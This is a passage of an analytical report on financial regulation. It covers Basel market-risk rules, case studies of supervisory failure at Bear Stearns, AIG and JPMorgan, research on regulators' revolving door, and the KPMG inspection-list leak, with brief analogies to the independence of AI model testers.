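### Expected shortfall, comparison tests and floors

After the financial crisis, the Committee rewrote the rules and published the final versions in December 2017 and January 2019. It kept internal models but tried to make them harder to abuse.

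The first change was to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If results follow a bell curve, this is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as a 99% VaR. The two differ when extreme losses are possible. For the position that might lose $500 million, the one-in-1,000 disaster makes up a twenty-fifth of the worst 2.5% of days, so the expected shortfall is about $500 million ÷ 25 = $20 million, while the VaR was zero. But expected shortfall also leaves out the disaster if the model doesn't include it, because nothing like it is in the data and nobody at the bank has imagined it.

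Averages of rare losses are hard to backtest, so the new rules still count VaR exceptions, but now do so for each trading desk as well as for the whole bank. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. These limits are lenient, since a desk whose 99% model really covered only 95% of days would have a 52% chance of staying within the limit of 12, according to the Committee's 1996 figures.

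A bank normally has two sets of models, one that prices its holdings for the accounts and a simpler one that estimates risk. The new profit-and-loss attribution test compares the daily profits and losses that the two produce. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that large differences reveal what the risk model leaves out or values differently. A supervisor can run this comparison without knowing which model is better. But both models belong to the same bank, and if they share a mistake their results will match, much as Goldman's second expert would endorse the first whether the first was right or wrong.

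The Committee also banned internal models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed computer systems, and restricted them for loans to banks and large companies. As a backstop, it added the output floor, which requires each bank to calculate its risk by the standard method as well and to use a total of at least 72.5% of that result. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, even if no one notices the error.

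The leverage ratio is a simpler backstop. It compares a bank's capital with its total assets and other commitments without measuring their riskiness, so there is no risk model to manipulate. But it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so it gives banks no reason to prefer the bond. The United States cut its extra requirement for the largest banks in late 2025. The minimum for their parent companies fell from 5% to 3% plus half of a surcharge that depends on the bank's importance to the financial system (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, objected that the change reduced capital requirements at the banks themselves by $219 billion and weakened the ratio as a backstop (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*). Michelle Bowman,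 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said it restored the ratio to that role. Both views have some merit, because a ratio that is usually the strictest requirement is no longer a backstop, while a lower one guards against fewer bad models.

### Where the reforms stand

The Committee wanted countries to apply the whole package from January 2023, but none of the three main Western jurisdictions did. The European Union has applied most of it since January 2025 and is raising its output floor in steps to 72.5% in 2030. It postponed the new market-risk rules twice, the second time until January 2027. Britain chose January 2027 for its own version and planned to delay the part about market-risk models by another year.

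American regulators abandoned their first Basel III proposal, from 2023, and issued a different one on 19 March 2026. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rule before the end of the month, according to *Bowman* (Schroeder, 2026). The March proposal set no date for banks to comply, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026).

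The proposal is stricter than the international standard on loans and looser on trading. It would end the use of internal models for credit risk. At the Federal Reserve's March meeting (*Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026), Bowman called this the most significant departure from the standard and said it would leave American banks with higher charges than their foreign peers. Banks could still use models for market risk, where, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), frequent data allow banks to calibrate them. This division is sensible because supervisors can check market risk forecasts quickly, while checking credit risk forecasts takes years.

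But the proposal also removes the output floor for market risk and makes the standard result a ceiling, so a model could lower a bank's requirement but never raise it above the standard amount. If the standard method gives $100 million and the model gives $50 million, the bank would need $50 million. If the model gives $120 million, it would need only $100 million. Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal, and he warned that other countries would drop the floor as well. The ceiling can be defended on the grounds that the standard method is deliberately cautious, but that doesn't justify removing the floor.

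Without a floor, more depends on the tests. Simpson Thacher notes that for the first three years, a desk that failed the new profit-and-loss attribution test would not automatically lose its model, although it would lose the model immediately if it failed backtesting.

Regulators can also get their own formulas wrong. *US FRTB glitch could spit out negative capital charges* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in June that the American draft gave banks too much credit for diversification between desks that use models and desks that use the standard method. In some cases the formula could produce a capital requirement below zero. The agencies had at least published the draft for comment, so outsiders could check the formula.

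They can't check a bank's private model in the same way, and desk-by-desk approval will require supervisors to make many more decisions. Barr said in March that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

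## Derivatives dealers: supervisors inside the firm

Backtesting takes two numbers a day, and a supervisor can do it from an office in another city. At the largest American firms, supervisors also met regularly with risk managers and read internal reports, and some worked in the bank's building. They could ask for almost any record, but they usually understood the trades less well than the traders did. Bear Stearns, AIG and JPMorgan all got into serious trouble under this kind of supervision, and official inquiries later established in unusual detail what each supervisor had known.

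### Bear Stearns: supervision by consent

In 2004 no American agency had clear power to supervise the parent companies of the big investment banks, and the European Union was threatening to restrict firms that lacked such a supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded by letting a firm's brokerage business calculate its capital with the firm's own models, instead of the SEC's standard formula, if the firm volunteered for SEC supervision of its whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

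The SEC ran the programme with about 25 people. A team of three monitored each firm, mainly through meetings and informal conversations. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders refused to lend to Bear Stearns even against good collateral, and JPMorgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. Six months later, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the SEC Office of Inspector General, described how the programme had handled the firm.

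The SEC was supposed to inspect each firm's risk controls before letting it use its own models. It approved four of the five firms before the inspectors had finished, and it approved Bear Stearns before they had sent the firm their list of deficiencies. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspections from the SEC's inspection office to the division that ran the programme. The division assumed that the inspection office would follow up its old findings, but the inspection office thought this was no longer its job. By September 2008 the division had not completed any inspections of its own.

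The monitors knew a good deal about what was wrong at Bear Stearns. Its mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded the firm's own limits. Its risk managers were short of staff, knew more about exotic derivatives than about mortgages, and had not reviewed the mortgage models on time. The firm also had about $33 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a 3% fall in their value would have wiped the shareholders out. The monitors did not press the firm to reduce its mortgages or its borrowing.

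Bear Stearns looked safe on paper because its capital exceeded 10% of its risk-weighted assets. If the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio use the same measure of capital, a firm with $33 of assets per dollar of capital can report 10% only by counting those assets as $10 or less. The 10% figure therefore depended on how the firm measured risk. Bear Stearns also used its VaR figures more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk, and its traders seem to have hedged with different models.

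Albert Kyle, a finance professor whom the Inspector General hired as an expert, found that the monitors had sometimes understood the danger very well. When they looked into problems at a Bear Stearns subsidiary in the spring of 2006, they identified "precisely the types of risks" that became the subprime mortgage crisis within a year. But they did not get the firm to plan for a collapse of the subprime market or to cut its subprime loans.

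In other places the supervisors did lack knowledge. The programme's test of whether a firm could survive a panic assumed that the firm could always borrow against good collateral. From late 2006 Bear Stearns was working on a harsher 60-day test that did not assume this. The supervisors could have learned something by asking why Bear Stearns trusted their test less than they did.

The slowest part of the SEC's oversight of Bear Stearns required no financial skill. The firm filed its annual report in February 2007, but SEC staff did not ask for more detail on its subprime mortgages until late September. The answer was due in October, but the SEC granted repeated extensions and it arrived on 31 January 2008. The second reviewer finished reading it on 2 April, after the firm had collapsed.

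The division that ran the programme called the Inspector General's report "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its staff, that nobody had interviewed its senior managers, and that much of the criticism rested on informal notes. It also pointed out that the whole banking industry had failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. The Inspector General did not claim that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns, though these objections would weaken such a claim. The division admitted it had known about the unfinished inspections, which its objections do not explain.

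Cox blamed the programme's design, which let a firm leave if it disliked the supervision. He ended the programme the day after the report came out, saying "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. By then Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and the other two firms were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

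### AIG: a savings-bank regulator and a derivatives dealer

AIG, then the world's largest insurer, also sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. By 2007 its AIG Financial Products unit had sold this protection on about $79 billion of securities built largely from mortgages.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the federal regulator of savings banks, or thrifts, and of many companies that owned one. According to its testimony to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the OTS became the supervisor of AIG's parent company in 2000, and AIG's thrift had $1.1 billion in assets (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2010). AIG as a whole had about $1 trillion in assets, so the part that the agency was used to supervising made up roughly a thousandth of the company.

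The swaps required AIG to give the buyer cash as security if the insured securities lost value or a rating agency downgraded AIG, and this term turned out to matter more than defaults. If AIG had insured $1 billion of securities and their market price fell by 20%, the buyer could demand up to about $200 million, although nobody had defaulted. Goldman Sachs asked AIG for almost $2 billion in this way in July 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). More demands followed, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued AIG in return for a stake of about 80%.

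C.K. Lee, who ran the OTS team responsible for AIG's finance unit, said the agency had regarded the swaps as "fairly benign products". He told ProPublica, in *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*, that "we missed the impact" of the collateral terms. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in its 2011 report that the OTS lacked the ability to supervise a company of AIG's size and complexity, did not recognise the risk in the swaps, and did not understand that its responsibility covered the whole company, including the unit that sold them. John Reich, who headed the agency, told the Commission that as late as September 2008, 14 months after Goldman Sachs' demand, he had "no clue" how much AIG might owe on its swaps.

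According to Risk.net's *Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms*, the agency said it was limited in what it could do because credit derivatives were an unregulated market. The Commission partly agreed. It blamed deregulation, which had also barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps, and AIG's success in "selecting a weak U.S. regulator" (Insurance Journal, 2011). But the lack of rules for the swaps did not prevent the agency from reading the contracts.

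Reading a collateral clause takes much less skill than pricing a mortgage security, but an examiner has to know to look for it. An examiner trained to judge whether home loans will default might reasonably have concluded that AIG's swaps were safe, because defaults on the insured securities did look unlikely. AIG is the clearest case in this section of a regulator that lacked the expertise to evaluate what it supervised.

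### The London Whale

JPMorgan's supervisors were better prepared. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 people inside the bank and conducted about 60 examinations there a year. Even so, they learned from newspapers in April 2012 about trades that cost the bank at least $6.2 billion. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces how this happened.

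The trades came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits. One of its portfolios traded credit indices, each of which bundles default swaps on many companies into a single contract. The portfolio was originally meant to make money if companies started to default. At the end of 2011, the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets so that the bank would need less capital. The obvious way was to sell the riskiest positions, but the traders estimated that even a $10 billion reduction would cost $516 million.

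Instead they kept the old bets and added opposite ones that would gain if companies stayed healthy. The two sets were supposed to cancel out, but they covered different companies and periods, and their prices did not move together. As losses mounted, the traders bought more, including $40 billion of the new bets in March. By the end of that month the portfolio had a face value of $157 billion, up from $51 billion at the start of the year. The trades were big enough to move the market, and the press called the unknown trader behind them the London Whale.

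In January the portfolio had pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. The office hurriedly adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported risk by half, ended the breach and left the traders room to buy more. The bank later found that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and contained calculation mistakes, and it went back to the old one in May. The office's reported VaR for the first quarter then rose from $67 million to $129 million.

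Other warnings were just as clear. The office broke its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and by mid-April it was over one limit by more than 1,000%. In February another risk measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Office staff dismissed this as "garbage". The final loss was close to that figure, probably partly by luck, but the measure was right about the scale of the danger.

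### What JPMorgan withheld and what the OCC missed

The bank kept a lot from its supervisors. It did not name the portfolio separately in any report to the OCC until 27 January 2012. A few days later the office's chief financial officer told examiners that the trading book would shrink, but the portfolio tripled over the next two months. He later said he had meant only risk-weighted assets. After the press reports in April, the bank repeatedly assured the OCC that there was nothing to worry about, then sent no update for more than two weeks. When two executives called on 4 May, they put the losses at about $1.6 billion, although the bank's own daily reports showed $2.3 billion.

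The traders were also understating their losses. Dealers quote a range of prices for a credit index, and the office had normally valued its holdings near the middle of the range. In late January it began choosing more favourable prices. By 16 March it had reported losses of $161 million for the year, which would have been $593 million at midpoint prices. On 9 May an OCC examiner asked the bank's chief risk officer when he had realised that the values were wrong, and he denied that they were wrong. In July the bank added $660 million to its first-quarter losses. It told the subcommittee that it had believed the traders were acting in good faith until it listened to their recorded phone calls in June.

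So the OCC had a good excuse for not knowing everything. But a lot of information did reach it:

| When | What reached the OCC | How the OCC responded |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2011 | Reports that the office had broken its stress limits eight times, once for seven weeks | It asked why, got no details and dropped the matter |
| Late 2011 | News of a $400 million trading gain | It did not ask where the money came from |
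| January 2012 | Notice of a new VaR model that would cut the office's reported risk by 44% | It did not ask why |
| January to April 2012 | Prompt reports of the broken risk limits | The subcommittee found no sign that anyone analysed them |
| February and March 2012 | Some monthly reports stopped arriving | It did not notice |
| 25 April 2012 | A weekly summary showing losses of $1.4 billion | Nobody called the bank, as the usual reader was on holiday |

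Examiners could have followed up everything in this table without being able to price a credit index. Judging whether the new VaR model was sound would have taken expertise, but any examiner could have asked how a portfolio's risk had fallen by almost half when the bank had not sold anything. Valuing a derivative is also hard when dealers disagree, and the bank's own controller at first accepted the traders' figures. But the bank's investment banking division was valuing identical contracts differently, and trading partners were disputing up to $690 million of collateral. An examiner did notice this contradiction in May and wrote to colleagues, "Does not add up."

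This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The examiners received many reports, and their trading team spent most of its time on the investment bank, which held more assets, so they can be forgiven for overlooking one weekly summary. The failure to investigate four months of broken limits is harder to excuse, and the OCC's own internal review criticised it. The OCC also never asked its derivatives specialists in London, where the traders worked, to examine the office.

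Examiners also knew that the bank could react angrily to questions. In December 2010 the OCC told the office to document its investment decisions. Ina Drew, who ran the office, objected for 45 minutes and accused the OCC of trying to "destroy" the business, according to the lead examiner for trading. Drew remembered a good two-way discussion. On another occasion, bank executives called examiners "stupid". The OCC kept its demand for documentation but failed to check within a year, as it normally would, whether the bank had complied.

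### Deference at the New York Fed

David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, had looked into this reluctance at another supervisor, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Beim (2014) told a Senate hearing that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had asked him in 2009 for a study of risk to the financial system. His confidential report found that many people at the New York Fed thought its supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful as a result. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

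Beim's interviewees gave several reasons for the deference. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* notes that examiners relied on good relations with bankers to do their jobs and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help. They had some reason to think so, because bankers who dislike an examiner can answer questions slowly or narrowly. Some interviewees thought the examiners lacked seniority and training, and others found it demoralising when banks complained and their managers did not back them up (CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014)).

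The New York Fed then recruited more outspoken examiners. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in compliance, making sure that banks follow the rules. The Fed assigned her to Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and dismissed her after seven months. She sued, claiming that her bosses had retaliated against her for refusing to withdraw a negative finding about the bank. ProPublica reported that a judge dismissed the case because the law she had sued under did not fit the facts, without deciding whether she was right.

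Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings. Fortune's *How Wall Street Defies Regulation* (2014) describes examiners who had doubts about a deal between Goldman Sachs and the Spanish bank Santander but then mainly congratulated themselves on asking tough questions. Segarra complained that information was discussed but led to no action.

The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra "based entirely on performance grounds" and not for raising concerns, according to PBS. Goldman Sachs said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there in 2007, 2008 and 2009. The recordings are good evidence of how some examiners talked about a bank, but they don't show why she lost her job. According to Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*, Beim told senators that the tapes illustrated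 the problems he had found and suggested that less had changed than he had hoped. Dudley insisted that supervision was stronger than ever (ProPublica's *Fed Tapes*).

### The same bank with a different examiner

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by the economists Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares how state and federal examiners grade the same banks. Interviews and tapes cannot show how much an examiner's attitude changes the verdict, because nobody knows what a stricter examiner would have said about the same bank. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners, on a timetable that the law sets in advance. Both apply the same rules and grade the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is, so the comparison separates the examiner's strictness from the bank's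 weakness.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed this by raising grades more often when their turn came. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal examiners. The federal examiners were probably more accurate as well as stricter, since more banks failed and less government aid was repaid where state examiners were more lenient.

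State examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, which a tough grade might hurt by making the bank lend less. Differences in staff and money explained a little of the gap. The economists found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

Federal examiners are not tough everywhere. Beim's deferential examiners were federal, but they dealt with a few giant banks, while the study mostly covers ordinary lenders that hold few complicated derivatives. An official who supervises one enormous bank every day may come to care about it much as a state official cares about the local economy. The study did not test this, but it showed that two trained examiners can reach different verdicts on the same bank for reasons other than skill.

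### Skill, information and willingness to act

Lack of expertise explains the most at AIG, where the supervisor misunderstood both the contracts and its own job. It explains less at Bear Stearns, where the SEC's monitors shared the industry's mistaken belief that a sound firm could always borrow against good collateral, but had also spotted the mortgage problem and did little about it. Their weak legal position partly excuses this, because a firm could have left the programme if they had pushed it too hard.

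JPMorgan's concealment made the OCC's job much harder, and without it the examiners might have acted before the worst trades in March. But the OCC already had enough information to start asking questions in 2011. Its main failing was a lack of persistence, which more derivatives experts would not have fixed unless someone was also responsible for following up every breach.

These causes overlap, because an examiner who only half understands a model will find it hard to insist that a senior banker is wrong. Some apparent timidity may therefore come from a lack of skill. If so, training would make examiners bolder as well as better informed, although the SEC's experience with Bear Stearns suggests that examiners who understand a risk do not always act on it.

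The inquiries also examined only disasters. When a supervisor talks a bank out of a bad trade, there is no loss to investigate, so these cases probably make supervision inside the firm look worse than it is. The cases are better evidence of why such supervision fails than of how often it fails.

Supervisors could avoid some of these failures by depending less on an individual's nerve. Under the backtesting rule, ten exceptions in a year normally raise a bank's capital requirement without anyone having to argue for it. But the limits that JPMorgan's traders broke were the bank's own, so it could raise or ignore them. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate every breach of such limits, and every new model that sharply lowers a bank's reported risk. An examiner could open either kind of investigation without knowing how to trade derivatives, though finishing it might require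 someone who does.

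## What studies of the revolving door have found

State bank examiners do not seem to have been lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. If anything, where examiners had graded banks harshly, more of them left for private jobs. Findings on other agencies are mixed, and a few studies find clear favouritism.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate. Some movement is hard to avoid, because an agency that can't build a product needs staff who know how the industry builds it, and firms want staff who know what the agency looks for.

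### Favours or skill

One theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. A rival theory is that firms hire former officials for their skill, which officials show by being strict. Miller and Curry (2026) quote a judge, Jed Rakoff, who thought the revolving door might slightly discourage prosecutors from charging executives, but that the career boost from convicting one more than offset this.

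Even if the skill theory is right, the revolving door could harm the public. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) points out that officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to favour complicated rules. It's also possible that the prospect of a well-paid job later mainly attracts able people to the agency and barely changes what they do there.

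Comparing officials who leave with officials who stay can't settle this, because the leavers may have been abler, or friendlier to business, from the start. A better test compares how one official treats different firms. Suppose an official approves 75% of applications from a firm that later hires her and 65% of everyone else's, while her colleagues approve 67% of that firm's applications and 65% of the rest. The firm's applications seem to be slightly better than average, which accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points in her gap. The other 8 look like favouritism, as long as she didn't choose which applications to handle. Ideally, a study would also have later evidence of whether her decisions were right.

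### Evidence that strictness pays

The best-known evidence for the skill theory is *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), which traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, some of which defend companies against the SEC. Winning was a poor measure of toughness because 93% of the cases settled, so the researchers looked at the damages, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

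Lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in SEC defence had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who went to a typical firm, those who went to a firm 25 percentile points higher in specialisation had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. The lawyers' ability alone may not explain this pattern, because good lawyers presumably went to other law firms too, and the pattern did not appear there.

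However, lawyers bound for specialist firms were weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. A larger problem is that the SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops, and never bringing a case is the biggest favour a lawyer can do a company. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that POGO had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

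Lucca and his colleagues used about 34,000 CVs from a professional networking site to track bank regulators' job moves between 1988 and 2013. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when their agency was issuing many severe orders against banks, whereas fewer should have left if officials were trading leniency for jobs. The number of people joining the agencies also rose at those times, by about six times as much.

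This is fairly weak evidence against favours, because the data show how strict each agency was in a given state, not how strict each person was. A bank that has just received a severe order needs staff who understand it, and it might hire a lenient examiner as readily as a tough one. The economists call their test "admittedly naïve".

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that when a financial firm announced that it had hired a former regulator as an executive, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Shareholders might welcome either the new executive's influence or their skill, so the rise alone doesn't distinguish between them. But over the next quarter, the firm-specific part of its share-price volatility fell by about 7.5%, and the firm reduced its borrowing relative to its size. Neither happened when the new executive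 came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Firms seem to have often hired these people to help control risk, perhaps because the regulator had told them to.

Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could observe only public enforcement, though, and much bank supervision is confidential. They conclude only that if officials are trading favours for jobs, they aren't doing it flagrantly.

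### Evidence of favours

The strongest evidence for favours comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied decisions on just over a million patent applications. The office sends each application to a group of specialists and assigns it to one of them more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like. Most inventors apply through law firms, which are also the main private employers of former examiners. The office's letters name both the examiner and the law firm.

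Examiners granted 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more patents to firms that later hired them, an increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lower figure compares each examiner's treatment of different firms, and also allows for some firms submitting better applications than others. An innocent explanation might still be that examiners come to admire a particular firm, approve its work and then apply to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this in several ways:

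- Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which were likely places for them to look for work.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Firms hired about three times as many in 2005 as in the recession year of 2009.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

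Later patents also cited the extra patents 21% to 27% less often than comparable ones, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through. This could happen without a secret deal, because an examiner may avoid annoying people she hopes to work with.

The effect is milder at private credit-rating agencies. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, a 2016 study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Elisabeth Kempf found roughly the same bias in another group of analysts, although those who moved were more accurate overall. An analyst can therefore be usually right and still favour a future employer.

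All these studies identify an interest in outside jobs only after somebody has taken one. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) observes it earlier. Federal law restricts what senior officials can do for a year after they leave, and it counts officials as senior if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who want to keep their options open can avoid the restriction by earning slightly less than the threshold.

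Federal pay records from 2004 to 2021 show salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 agencies. The economists estimate that 49% of regulators at these agencies responded to the rule, and that staying below the threshold cost them about $6,400 a year. The SEC is a useful check because its staff were exempt until 2013, and the clustering appeared there only afterwards. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a version of the paper from three months earlier, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the share at 31% and the average loss in pay at $11,000.

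When the restriction reached the SEC, enforcement also increased among lawyers above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just worsened. That suggests their prospects had been making them more lenient, the opposite of what deHaan's team found at the same agency. Both results could be right, because a lawyer might bring fewer cases but fight hard in each. deHaan's team measured how hard lawyers pressed cases they had already filed, while the later study measured how much enforcement lawyers undertook.

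### Loyalty to a former employer

Officials who come from industry bring its knowledge, but also some of its habits. The SEC employs accountants who used to work for the four largest audit firms, and they review the accounts of companies that those firms audit. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) examined whether reviewers treat a former employer's work differently. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Texas McCombs' summary of the version due to appear in The Accounting Review in 2026, reports that reviewers were less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts if their former employer had audited them.

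These reviewers had no financial stake in the company or the audit firm, but they may have trusted methods they had once used or colleagues they remembered as careful. The bias faded over several years at the agency. deHaan's team found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers, but the sample was much smaller and the job was different, since lawyers go to court after deciding that something is wrong, while reviewers still have to notice it.

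This finding is awkward for agencies that hope to learn how to evaluate systems by hiring people who have built them. These hires' knowledge of a former employer's methods is most useful in the cases where they are most likely to overlook a mistake.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the jobs.

| Officials | Can they identify a likely employer? | Can employers see their skill? | Who decides? | What the studies found |
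|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Yes, its name is on the letters | Only a little | Usually one junior examiner | Favours to future employers |
| Credit analysts | Yes, they rate it | Partly, as later events test the ratings | Usually a committee | Small favours |
| SEC trial lawyers | Roughly, as it defends similar cases | Yes, it may face them in court | The lawyer and senior officials | Mostly tougher lawyers in specialist firms |
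| Bank regulators | Often, as they supervise it | Partly, as much of their work is confidential | A team and its managers | More departures in strict periods |

An examiner can favour a firm only if she can identify it and nobody overrules her. A supervisor must sign off a junior patent examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a formality. Rejecting an application also does little for a patent examiner's reputation, whereas possible employers can see a lawyer win a large settlement.

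The employer's interest also matters. A patent law firm wants its clients to get patents, so it benefits from a lenient examiner. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC may get more business when the SEC is aggressive. Zheng's *The revolving door* builds on this idea with a "market expansion theory," in which officials have a reason to increase demand for the services they will later sell.

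Whether the revolving door is harmful depends on the context, as *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also argues. People who test frontier AI models have only a handful of obvious employers, which makes their situation similar to that of the patent examiners. Having several people sign off each result and publishing enough for outsiders to judge the work would make it more like that of the SEC's trial lawyers.

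### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

None of these studies would detect an official who takes a regulator's confidential information to a new job. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people who brought such information from its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspection.

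The SEC said that KPMG had a high rate of deficiencies in its inspected audits and had made better results a priority. According to prosecutors, the firm received about twice as many criticisms as its competitors in 2014.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* recounts his first week, based on his later testimony. On his first day, senior people at KPMG took him to lunch and questioned him about the inspection plans. On his second day, after he had seemed uneasy, a senior manager told him to remember where his paycheck came from. On his fourth day, he told his new boss, Thomas Whittle, that he knew which audits the PCAOB would inspect that year and had taken documents with him. Whittle came to Sweet's office that evening and asked for the list.

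Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, followed Sweet to KPMG later that year. Prosecutors said she had passed on confidential information before she left, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*. In 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, sent her that year's list of planned inspections. Sweet and Holder then went over the listed audits with Whittle and two other KPMG partners, David Middendorf and David Britt. They gave other partners false reasons for the extra reviews. KPMG later admitted altering completed audits before the inspectors arrived, according to CAalley's *US seeks to set aside convictions in KPMG audit scandal*.

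In January 2017 the PCAOB passed Wada over for promotion. He took information about that year's inspections, which he called a "grocery list", and sent it to Holder. He also gave her his CV and asked her to help him get a job at KPMG. According to The Accountant, the scheme ended when Sweet told a KPMG partner that one of her audits was on the list. The partner reported this to her supervisor, and the report eventually reached the firm's lawyers, so the leak was discovered within KPMG rather than by the PCAOB.

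In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, partly because its auditors had shared answers to internal training exams and some had manipulated the pass marks.

Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in March 2019. A judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison. The main charge was wire fraud, which requires an attempt to obtain money or property. But in 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance information about a regulator's plans was not property in this sense.

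Prosecutors moved to drop the charges against Middendorf and Wada in August 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger*. That December the appeals court sent the case back so that the trial court could dismiss it (King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023)). The trial judge later threw out the other four convictions, so none of the six now stands. Holder's had included conspiracy to defraud the SEC, a charge that the new ruling did not affect. The reversals were based on the meaning of "property", not on a finding that the leak had never happened.

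The leak did more damage than a single lenient inspector could have. If a regulator secretly selects 50 of a firm's 1,000 audits to inspect, those 50 are a fair guide to the other 950. But if the firm knows which 50 were selected and repairs only those, even perfect inspections can give the wrong answer about the rest. The same could happen to an AI testing institute if a departing employee takes its secret test questions to a developer.

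### Remedies and their cost

Cooling-off periods are the most common remedy. Under the federal rule in the pay study, senior officials may not contact their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving, but they may advise an employer behind the scenes from the first day. Bank examiners face a stricter rule: for a year after leaving, they may not accept any pay from a bank they supervised.

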